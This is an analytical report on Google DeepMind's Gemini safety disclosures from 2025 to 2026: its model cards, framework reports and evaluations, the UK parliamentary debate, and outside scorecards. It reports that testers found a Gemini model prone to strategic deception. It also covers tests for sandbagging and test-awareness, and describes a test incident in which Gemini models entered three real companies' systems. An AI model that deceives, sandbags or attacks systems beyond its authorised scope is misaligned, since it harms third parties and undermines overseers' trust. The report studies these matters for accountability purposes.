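Another MP asked that summer whether the government would make testing before deployment mandatory. Clark replied that the government would introduce AI legislation. According to TIME, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. Miller told the magazine that voluntary commitments were "just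 not working" and that it was time for real regulation.

On 10 December 2025, MPs held a 90-minute debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they do not vote on the topic. Miller says PauseAI proposed the debate, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. He also says several of the letter's signatories spoke. The transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025) shows two: Ben Lake and Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate.

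Neither of them mentioned the letter or Gemini 2.5 Pro, nor did anyone else. Mohamed brought up Google DeepMind only to praise its Nobel Prize-winning work on proteins. He did complain that UK AISI depends on the goodwill of companies, which was the underlying problem in the Gemini case. Anneliese Dodds, who had not signed the letter, came closest to repeating its accusation when she said she did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were following international agreements. She asked for a law requiring tests before release and transparency about safety. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and that he could not predict when legislation would come.

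The government had meanwhile reached a non-binding agreement with Google DeepMind that included closer work with UK AISI on safety research, according to a ministerial answer of 29 December on Parallel Parliament. In February 2026, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords, said the two would exchange more technical information about what frontier models can do and the security risks they pose. Closer cooperation may improve testing, but it does not give the public any right to know what the institute tested or when.

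Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, though UK AISI aims to publish results where it can. If the government will not confirm which companies have given it access, the public depends largely on the companies to disclose it, which makes paragraph VIII more important than its mild wording suggests.

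Dodds tried again in May 2026, this time citing a different company's AI. Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images, and she asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that some of those images were already illegal and that the government was having "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief. He announced no change.

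## The later documents: what Google disclosed from August 2025 to October 2026

British ministers would not say whether Google had kept its promises, so the best public evidence of a response is in the safety documents for its later models. The fullest of these contain far more than Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google published them at or close to release. But after a full framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google mostly published summaries until its second framework report in August 2026. In October, it published a report of more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon.

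### The releases compared

Google lists a date for each model card, usually that of the latest update, so a card can appear to have been published later than it was. For example, Google lists 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card came out in April. The cards themselves give only a month and do not state when the public first had access to the model.

| Model | First public access | Date on Google's list | Results for severe risks | Outside testing |
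|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Alert thresholds reached for weapons and cyber attacks | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Separate framework report, 25 pages | Findings for each risk, testers unnamed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | One table in the card | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not stated | 19 May 2026 | Relies on 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests | Not mentioned |
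| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not stated | 21 July 2026 | Relies on 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | One table in the card, plus a framework report | Not mentioned in the card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not stated | 2 September 2026 | Relies on 3.7 Flash | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | After 1 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Report of more than 90 pages | A section for each type of misuse |

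The table includes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that spends longer on hard problems, only for its date and thresholds. It came out four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter cannot be the reason its card was published promptly, although the complaints of that spring may be.

Google's timing improved greatly. It took 22 days to publish anything about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had cards ready on release day for its next two Pro models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* announced that model on 13 August 2026, the same date as its card.

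The table has no column for the fourth measure, a change in a standing rule, because every entry would be the same. Google began publishing its safety documentation faster but did not commit to maintaining that pace.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro report contains

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that, to help developers, it includes "more essential information" than earlier cards. The more important change was the separate framework report. The report is dated only by month, so it may have come out up to 12 days after the model.

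Google's use of the "preview" label also changed. In April 2025, Google said it had no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was experimental. Seven months later, it published a card and a full set of results for a model it still called a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December, calls that model "Gemini 3 Pro Preview".

#### Cyber attacks

The report's most informative results are for cyber attacks. The older set of tests has 12 hard challenges, each on a single skill, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. One success in 75 attempts was enough for a challenge to count as solved. In two of the 11, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind counted both as solved after its experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have succeeded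 the intended way.

That put the model over the alert threshold. Google bases its conclusion that the model was still below the critical level on the newer set of 13 challenges, each of which simulates a whole attack. For example, a model might have to break into one machine, map the network and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

This is decent evidence, but less than it appears from the numbers. Google called the results preliminary and gave no partial scores. A model that got through most of every attack would score 0 out of 13, the same as one that failed at the first step, even though it would be much closer to the critical level. Google wrote that it hoped to report more on the newer tests later.

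#### Weapons

The assessment of weapons risk depends more on expert judgment. Specialists worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what an attacker could find online. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mainly saved time. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable but added little to what is already online. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second lowest of four grades.

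Google also drew on a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet. Such trials are valuable because they test practical laboratory skills that written questions cannot measure. But this one used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not report its results separately.

Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google also wrote in the report that "subsequent analysis" had settled the matter, but did not include the analysis.

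Google then revised its framework in September 2025 to give more weight to the real-world harm a model would be likely to cause. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the weapons alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark and about as well on a virology one. The revision may well be an improvement, since a model that knows a lot of biology is not necessarily useful to a terrorist. But Google chose the new threshold, ran the tests and judged the result, and the report does not state what the threshold is.

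#### Manipulation, AI research and loss of control

To test for harmful manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than the older model.

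Google uses RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, to track the automation of AI research. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of five tasks and about the same on the others. Google said the overall score was "substantially below" the alert threshold, which it again did not publish.

The least flattering findings concern loss of control. Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's staff accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection (it solved 1 of 4 challenges) and at understanding its own situation (3 of 11).

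Google also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and found none. It found that the model sometimes recognised it was in an artificial environment. In one training run, the model's reasoning included the line "My trust in reality is fading" and an emoticon of someone flipping a table.

Nobody had asked for these details, and Google could easily have left them out. Its decision to include them is good evidence that the report was more than public relations.

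### The unnamed testers

The Gemini 3 Pro report covers outside testing for every area of risk. It gives no dates and refers throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell who did the testing or how many groups were involved.

The outside evaluators tested an earlier version of the model, which Google described as similar to the final version. Google argued that the difference did not matter because its own capability tests showed no material gap between the two. Google also ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version, then ran limited checks on the final one.

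Readers have to trust that the earlier version was similar to the released one, but testing an earlier version is not necessarily a fault, because outsiders must start before the model is finished if they are to influence its release. Google wrote that their findings informed its decision on whether the model had reached a critical level, which suggests that they reported back in time. This and UK AISI's access to Gemini 3 before its release are clear improvements on what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

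Google did name some testers elsewhere. In a post of 11 December about its partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, "including Gemini 3". Google had given TIME the same three names in August. Even so, a reader of the report could not match any of them to a finding.

A commenter on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter could not understand why Google left the testing institutions unnamed. If the testers were named, the commenter argued, they could confirm the basic facts on release day and say whether they had serious concerns, even if their full reports took longer.

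Google named some of the omitted organisations in a blog post three weeks later, so confidentiality does not explain why it left them out. There may be good reasons to withhold other names. For example, a small group that specialises in chemical weapons might not want the attention.

### The return to summaries

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro and described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks. Google ran a full evaluation under the Frontier Safety Framework, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarizes the results in one table. For more detail, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which cannot include results for the later model.

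Some entries in the table are informative. The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is the score of a good human solution. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution ran in 94 seconds. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold for automating AI research.

A model beat the human reference score without triggering a warning. Google may have been right not to treat this as a warning, because a handful of short tasks is much less demanding than running a research programme. But Google did not say what score would trigger one, which readers would reasonably want to know.

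The card's coverage of cyber attacks is weaker than the November report's. Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. It gave no scores and did not say whether the model could complete any of the 13 simulated attacks, the test on which Google's verdict about Gemini 3 Pro had depended.

The card also leaves unclear whether anyone checked for deception again, because it mentions neither the outside testers' finding about Gemini 3 Pro nor any outside testing. Google had played down that finding partly because Gemini 3 Pro had little awareness of its situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. It was no better at avoiding detection, so Google's reassurance may still have held.

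The next two cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), contain even less. Both rely on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google did extra cyber testing on both models and reported only that they were below the critical level.

On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only one full report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which was more than eight months old.

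The cards also became tedious to use. To find out which safety policies apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to go from its card to those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash in turn.

### Do updates to a tested model need less?

Google defends the shorter cards by arguing that fully assessing every update would be wasteful. Under the process in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google repeats the assessment for a later version of a tested model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

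A second argument is that the alert thresholds leave a margin, which Google calls a "safety buffer", meant to cover models developed between rounds of tests.

This is reasonable in principle. Google releases a new Gemini model every month or two, and a 25-page report on each would mostly repeat the last one. Safety staff probably have more useful work to do. The argument clearly holds for Gemini 3 Flash, which Google described as less capable than the Gemini 3 Pro model it had already tested.

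The argument for testing less does not justify the short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had already run the full evaluation. The short card saved only the effort of writing up the results.

Gemini 3.6 Flash is the most doubtful case. Google justified relying on Gemini 3.1 Pro by calling it the "most generally capable model" it had, and wrote that 3.6 Flash was not materially better in any of the areas that the framework covers. Yet the same card shows 3.6 Flash ahead of 3.1 Pro on all eight benchmarks in its comparison table:

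| Benchmark | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 63.9% | 42.6% |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 49% | 12% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (coding in a terminal) | 78.0% | 73.8% |

The gain of 21 points in machine learning engineering looks material, because the automation of AI research is one of the framework's risk areas. Companies do choose benchmarks that flatter their new models, and Google acknowledged that 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding". Google may have had internal results showing that the gain was not material, but it did not publish any.

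Google evidently thought the next update needed a new assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published 23 days after the 3.6 card, has its own table of results under the April 2026 framework. The model reached the alert threshold for weapons. Some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google still judged the model to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

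This shows that a model in the cheaper Flash line could come closer to a critical level for weapons than Gemini 3.1 Pro had, according to Google's own tests. Treating Flash models as minor updates was therefore becoming risky. It doesn't show that 3.6 Flash would have set off the same alert, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was better at biology and Google was using a newer version of its framework.

The Flash models mattered so much partly because Google had no new flagship. In August, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.7 Flash Launched; Google Still Silent On Delayed Flagship Model* that Google still had not given a launch date for the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. If Google publishes full reports only for flagships, delaying a flagship also delays the next full report, while the smaller models keep improving.

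Google did not wait this time, and the 3.7 Flash card links to a separate Gemini 3.7 framework report, the second of its kind and the first in about nine months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again relied on the previous model's results. This was easier to justify than it had been for 3.6 Flash, because the previous model was newly tested and only three weeks old.

In the 3.8 Flash card, Google reports that violations of its safety policies in several languages rose by 5.4 percentage points, which it describes as a slight regression. Google does not give the underlying rate, so readers cannot judge whether that description is fair. This is one of the oldest faults in the cards, and it also appeared in the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google added that its staff had reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

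### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. On 30 September 2026 it gave the model to cyber defenders (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google had vetted these organisations through its Fairwind Program, and they could use the model without its usual guardrails on cyber tasks, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Zorz (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later.

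The card on Google's list is dated 13 October. Google published a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the same day. If the full report came out with the card and post, the defenders had been using the model for 13 days by then, and the public for 12 days at most, possibly not at all.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a much wider scope than the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its chapters on weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation each include the threats Google considered, an assessment against the critical levels and a section on independent outside testing. The weapons chapter also covers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed, a subject the Gemini 3 Pro report left mostly to an appendix.

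The most useful addition in the Argon report may be its eight pages on safeguards, because once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the safeguards matter more than another measure of its ability. The Gemini 3 Pro report described Google's protections against misuse and mentioned that internal and external teams tried to break them, but it published no results. The Argon report separately evaluates how much dangerous material the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions.

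Loss of control gets the most space, at about 30 pages. Google's main findings on AI research were that the model was not significantly speeding it up from end to end, and that some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. Google also set out the key assumptions behind its wider assessment of loss of control, which gives critics something specific to dispute. Another section covers cheating and overreach, where a model games its instructions or does more than anyone asked.

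The seven pages on cyber capabilities look brief next to the fifteen on manipulation, given that Google built the first release around the model's cyber skills. But the chapters on safeguards and trusted access also cover cyber risks.

The 13-day gap meant that journalists had no safety report to compare with Google's claims when they first wrote about Argon. Those stories were about what Argon could do, and included Google's claim, reported by Kovacs, that it had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world. But a short delay during a restricted release is much less serious than 22 days of public access, and giving defenders a head start may have made the later release safer.

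### The score on the lawmakers' demands

The table scores the releases that came after the lawmakers' letter against its three demands.

| Release | 1. Deployment means public access | 2. Timeline for reports | 3. Testers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | In practice | Prompt, but no commitment | Some names published elsewhere, no dates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | In practice | Prompt summary, but no commitment | No |
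| Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 Flash | No definition | Mostly an earlier model's results, no commitment | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | In practice | Prompt, but no commitment | Not in the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No definition | At most 12 days after public access, no commitment | Partly: describes the outside tests |

No release met the lawmakers' first two demands as worded, because both were for a written commitment. In practice, though, Google did much of what the lawmakers wanted. It stopped using preview status as a reason to publish nothing, and it published safety documents for its Pro models on the day they were released.

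Google's record is worst on the third demand, even though meeting it required no new policy, only a few lines in each document. For Gemini 3 Pro, a persistent reader could put together a partial list of testers from other sources. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and most of the Flash models, the cards do not show whether anyone outside Google tested the model.

Argon also shows a weakness in the first demand. Under the lawmakers' definition, Google had not deployed Argon on 30 September, although outside organisations were already using it with fewer restrictions than the public would have. If staged releases become normal, a definition based on public access will not cover the period when a new model's most dangerous abilities are available with the fewest restrictions. Limiting access to vetted defenders is still a sensible precaution, and a rule that discouraged it would do harm.

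## An unplanned test: the Gemini security incident of May 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the computer systems of three real companies during a security test. Google had known since late 2025 that critics would look for a safety document whenever it released a model, but nobody was looking for news of an incident like this. Google confirmed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached the company.

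No product launch forced Google to discuss the incident, and its practice of publishing model cards did not cover it. The incident is therefore better evidence of what Google discloses voluntarily than another model card published on time would be.

### What happened, and who knew

Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models, ran the exercise. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that it was a "capture the flag" test, in which Gemini had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one. Irregular told the Journal that the model had unintentionally been given internet access. Gemini then entered the systems of three real companies as if they were part of the exercise.

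Accounts differ on whether Gemini broke out of the test environment or the environment had been left open by mistake. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, writes that the model bypassed safeguards. Irregular, the testing firm, attributes the incident to its own mistake. Irregular's account is more believable, because a testing firm has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing mistake.

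The harm seems to have been small. The model reportedly took no information from any of the three companies (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026), and Google says the model did no damage (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

Google did not say which Gemini model was involved, so readers cannot connect the incident to any model card. Sabin describes such exercises as routine testing before deployment, which suggests that Google may have been preparing to release the model.

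The date Google found out matters because its silence began then. A spokesperson for Irregular told Sabin that the firm had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says Irregular told Google in May, but this is probably a confusion with the date of the test. The July date makes Irregular look slow, so it would have had good reason to mention an earlier warning.

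If the July date is right, Google kept the incident from the public for seven or eight weeks. In that time it published safety documents for two new models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google did act in private. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware" and had worked with Irregular to change the firm's testing. She did not say when the three companies found out. In the statements the press quoted, she did not mention telling any government. Google's framework probably did not require the company to do so, since its passage on informing authorities covers only models that reach a critical capability level.

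Telling the three companies was more urgent than telling the public, because the companies could then fix their systems. But a private warning doesn't inform others with an interest in the incident, such as a business deciding whether to let Gemini work unsupervised on its network.

### Google's reasons for staying silent

Google told the Journal that it had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it "model misalignment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarises coverage by The Verge. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for. Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and said the model had stopped each time it became clear that the target was a real company. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," Adkins said.

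This argument has some merit. Irregular had instructed the model to attack a company, and the model attacked what appeared to be that company. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) makes the same argument about similar incidents at OpenAI. If a model behaves aggressively in what it was told is an exercise, it is following instructions, and the missing containment is at fault. Kerns also blames human error. It would have been much more alarming if the model had carried on after discovering its mistake.

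The word "appropriately" is still too generous. Gemini stopped only after entering the systems, and this happened three times. A professional security tester is expected to confirm that a target is within the agreed limits before attacking it. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, told the Journal that models were "going outside the bounds of what they should be doing" and carrying out real cyber attacks. The Verge noted that Adkins did not explain why breaking containment and targeting outside companies were not misalignment.

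Google also compared the model to ethical hackers who find security flaws for companies through bug bounty programmes, 凤凰网 reports. The comparison leaves out consent, since a company with a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws and sets the rules, whereas these three companies did not know that anyone was testing them.

Even if Google is right that the model was not misaligned, the incident could still be worth disclosing. A powerful model had reached the internet from a test that was meant to be closed and had entered other people's systems, and Google apparently did not learn of it for about two months. Those facts help show how safely the industry tests its models. Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding need not cause harm or reveal a wider pattern to be worth sharing, according to 凤凰网. That position is sensible, though it was also convenient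 for Chen, whose company competes with Google and had already disclosed its own incidents.

Google said the incident was not the kind that called for disclosure, which suggests that the public would have heard nothing if the Journal had not asked. That explanation also rules out a more charitable reading of the delay. Seven weeks would not be outrageous for a company that was still investigating and meant to publish its findings, but Google did not say it was still investigating.

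In Google's favour, AI developers had no settled standard for which incidents to announce. Chen was discussing a new framework for reporting them, and that same weekend the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States wanted to work with China on a system for disclosing potentially serious incidents, as Kitson reports. Legal duties to report aside, Google had to decide for itself whether to announce this one. Its main competitors had faced much the same decision a few weeks earlier.

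### How Google's rivals handled theirs

Four developers disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during testing:

| Developer | What its models did | First disclosure (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accounts on several other services | About 21 July |
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | 30 July |
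| Meta | Entered one outside service | About two weeks after OpenAI |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies | 18 September |

OpenAI is an imperfect comparison for Google. Its attack on Hugging Face was more serious than anything reported about Gemini, and the victim was a well-known technology company that could have made the attack public itself. OpenAI may have felt it had little choice but to disclose it. OpenAI also disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with the firm about internet access.

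Anthropic's case is close to a controlled comparison. Anthropic used the same testing firm, its models also entered the systems of three organisations, and Irregular has confirmed that the cases at all four developers were part of one issue. Anthropic announced its case on 30 July, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If Anthropic learned of the problem from Irregular's notice, as Google apparently did, it took days to go public. Google took 50 days longer and went public only after a newspaper had found out.

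Anthropic made its announcement just over a week after OpenAI's, when the subject was already in the news and one more admission would attract less blame. Google had the same opportunity, and disclosure became safer each time another company came forward. By mid-August, Google could have published a short statement saying that Irregular's problem had affected Gemini too. It would have been the fourth company to make such a disclosure, and its statement would probably have been the least newsworthy.

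Google might also have considered its case too minor to mention. Anthropic had more to explain, because another of its models had tried to trick a real developer into accepting malicious code, as TechSpot reports. Yet Meta disclosed an incident involving a single outside service, so size does not explain the difference very well.

凤凰网 describes the Journal's story as answering a question left over from the summer about whether Google had had an incident like those at the other three companies. Google knew the answer for most of that time, and it let the other companies take the criticism while its own record looked cleaner than it was. As far as the coverage shows, it did not lie to anyone about the incident.

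Constantin argues that the incidents were largely one problem at one supplier, and that the public misunderstood them. The press had covered them as a string of separate breakouts. If four developers had lost control of four models, that would be worrying news about what AI can do, but one badly configured test environment shows that developers need to choose and supervise their suppliers carefully.

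This makes the incident less frightening but Google's silence harder to defend, because Google had less to be embarrassed about if the fault was mainly Irregular's. Disclosure would also have helped people, including others who hire testing firms, see how far Irregular's problem reached.

The fault was not entirely Irregular's. A source told Sabin that the developers and the testing firm had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. The source was speaking about the earlier incidents, but Irregular says that Gemini's involved the same security issues. Before a developer gives a capable model to an outside firm, the two should presumably agree on whether the model can get online.

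The rivals' conduct had faults too. TechSpot points out that none of the four companies publicly apologised. Anthropic's models had also gone undetected for months, and all four developers seem to have relied on Irregular to notice the problem.

### How much one incident can show

The four measures of responsiveness cover what Google publishes about a model when it releases it, so they do not apply to the incident. The lawmakers had not asked Google to announce accidents either, so Google did not ignore any of their demands by staying quiet.

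The incident can help show how broad the change after 2025 was. Google might have become more open in general, or it might only have learned to have a document ready on release day. Either would explain the punctual model cards of the following months, but the two lead to different expectations about how Google would handle an accident that outsiders don't know about. Google's conduct fits the narrower change better.

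It is weak evidence, however, because it is a single case with some unusual features. Irregular ran the test and made the mistake, Google may have had contractual or legal reasons for caution, and the three companies may not have wanted attention. These reasons would better justify leaving out names and technical details than saying nothing, and Google confirmed the incident in September without naming the companies. Still, deciding whether to disclose the incident was more complicated than deciding whether to publish test results Google already had.

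Security teams also have a different tradition of disclosure from the one behind model cards. They commonly tell the affected party first and the public later, if at all, because an early announcement can help attackers. Adkins, who leads security engineering, described the incident in those terms and mentioned her team's "long track record" of reporting weaknesses in other people's systems. Google may have handled the incident as ordinary security work and never seriously considered it as AI safety news. That explanation is less cynical than supposing that Google decided to hide it, but it would also mean that nobody with the authority to publish saw why the public might care.

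Journalists asked Google in April 2025 whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google didn't tell TIME about UK AISI's late access until August. In both 2025 and 2026, Google had an awkward fact about how its testing had gone and disclosed it to a reporter who was already working on a story.

Two episodes are a small sample, and not a random one, because both are known only through journalists who pursued them. If Google chose to disclose something awkward, the disclosure would be a paragraph in a long report and perhaps never become a news story, so press coverage tends to overrepresent the cases in which Google kept quiet. But it also misses any incident that Google kept to itself and no reporter discovered.

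Google also sometimes reveals unflattering facts without being pressured. It published the findings on deception in the Gemini 3 Pro report without a journalist having to force them out.

The evidence still supports the more limited claim that Google has volunteered unflattering results about its models when they came from planned tests and had a place in a scheduled document, but has been slower to disclose unflattering facts about the testing itself. Those facts include a government institute getting a model late and an exercise reaching real companies. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but enough to justify watching for one.

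Anything Google wrote about the incident after 18 September, including the Gemini 4 Argon report in October, can't help settle the question, because the Journal had already reported the incident by then. A better test would be another accident that outsiders don't know about, but they could judge the result only if Google disclosed the accident or someone else discovered it.

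## Outside scorecards: where Google stands among AI developers

Google's rivals disclosed their testing incidents sooner, but one episode is a poor basis for ranking companies. Researchers and campaigners have made broader comparisons, and the two that give a full ranking put Google third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

A grade measures how good a company's practices are, so a middling grade does not show that its response to criticism was middling. Measuring that response requires comparing at least two editions of a scorecard with similar methods, which few scorecards offer.

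### The White House commitments before the dispute

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Google came third with 76.7%, behind OpenAI with 83.3% and Anthropic with 80%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

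The researchers used only what each company had published about itself, not answers to a questionnaire. Their cutoff was 31 December 2024, twelve weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Seven of the 30 questions, or just under a quarter of the score, concern public reporting, the commitment most relevant to the later dispute. Google did well on these. Its total means that it missed seven points, and the published results place five of them elsewhere:

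- two of the three points for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model
- one for sharing information with the government
- one for testing all the risks that the commitments list
- one for helping citizens understand AI, which no company earned

Google therefore lost at most two of the seven points for public reporting, so it scored at least five. OpenAI, which ranked first overall, scored exactly five.

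By this measure, Google entered 2025 with a reporting record at least as good as the top-scoring company's. But the measure is lenient. None of its questions covers when a report came out, so a safety report published months after release could earn the same point as one published on release day. Wang and colleagues also describe their work as a one-off analysis, so it is a useful baseline but cannot show whether Google changed.

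### Two scorecards that say less about safety reports

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The researchers ask each company for a report on itself and then award points. Most companies supplied a report for the December 2025 edition, in which xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points.

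Google took part, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists Google's answers with the points they earned. The first 20 questions are about training data, and Google got 5 of the 20 points. For instance, it explained which tools website owners can use to keep their content out of its training data, but would not name its main data sources. Google argued that such details would help attackers tamper with the data. That may be a fair reason to withhold the sources, but Google also declined to give the data's total size or mix of languages, and gave no reason for either.

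These points have little to do with whether Google tests its models for severe risks and publishes the results. A company could be secretive about its data and open about its safety tests. Comparing Google's total with its 2024 total would not help much either, because Stanford changed the questions in 2025 and made them harder.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a tracker of the Seoul commitments. It grades the safety frameworks that companies had promised to publish by February 2025. It doesn't grade reports on individual models, so Google's grade would not be affected even if it published every model card months late.

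### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is the only scorecard with several recent editions to compare. Its summer edition came out on 17 July 2025. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is not neutral, since its president, Max Tegmark, said alongside the results that self-regulation was not working and called for binding safety standards. However, a panel of outside experts on AI and its governance assigns the grades.

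The Future of Life Institute's staff collect evidence on each company and send companies a survey they can use to add to it. The experts then grade each company in six areas, and the overall score is the plain average of the six. The winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) followed in December, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July.

| Google's grades | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
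|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D− | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | C− | C− |
| Information sharing | B | C | B− |
| **Overall** | **C− (1.76)** | **C (2.08)** | **C (2.01)** |
| Evidence collected until | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Google answered the survey | No | Yes | Yes |

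Google came third in every edition. In the latest, Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. Meta was well behind in fourth place with 1.32, and xAI got a failing grade with 0.65.

Safety reports, the kind of document Google's critics wanted, account for about a sixth of the overall score, because only the first area, risk assessment, depends mainly on them. The other areas include protection for whistleblowers, watermarks on AI-generated content and plans for controlling future AI. Even the "information sharing" area has no indicator for model cards. Its indicators include lobbying and whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

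One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, but it records only whether a company signed them and how far its safety framework has progressed. Google does well enough on that indicator, but the lawmakers' accusation concerned other paragraphs of the commitments. None of the 37 indicators in the latest edition measures how long a company takes to publish a safety report after a release, so the index does not capture the original complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

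### What changed between editions

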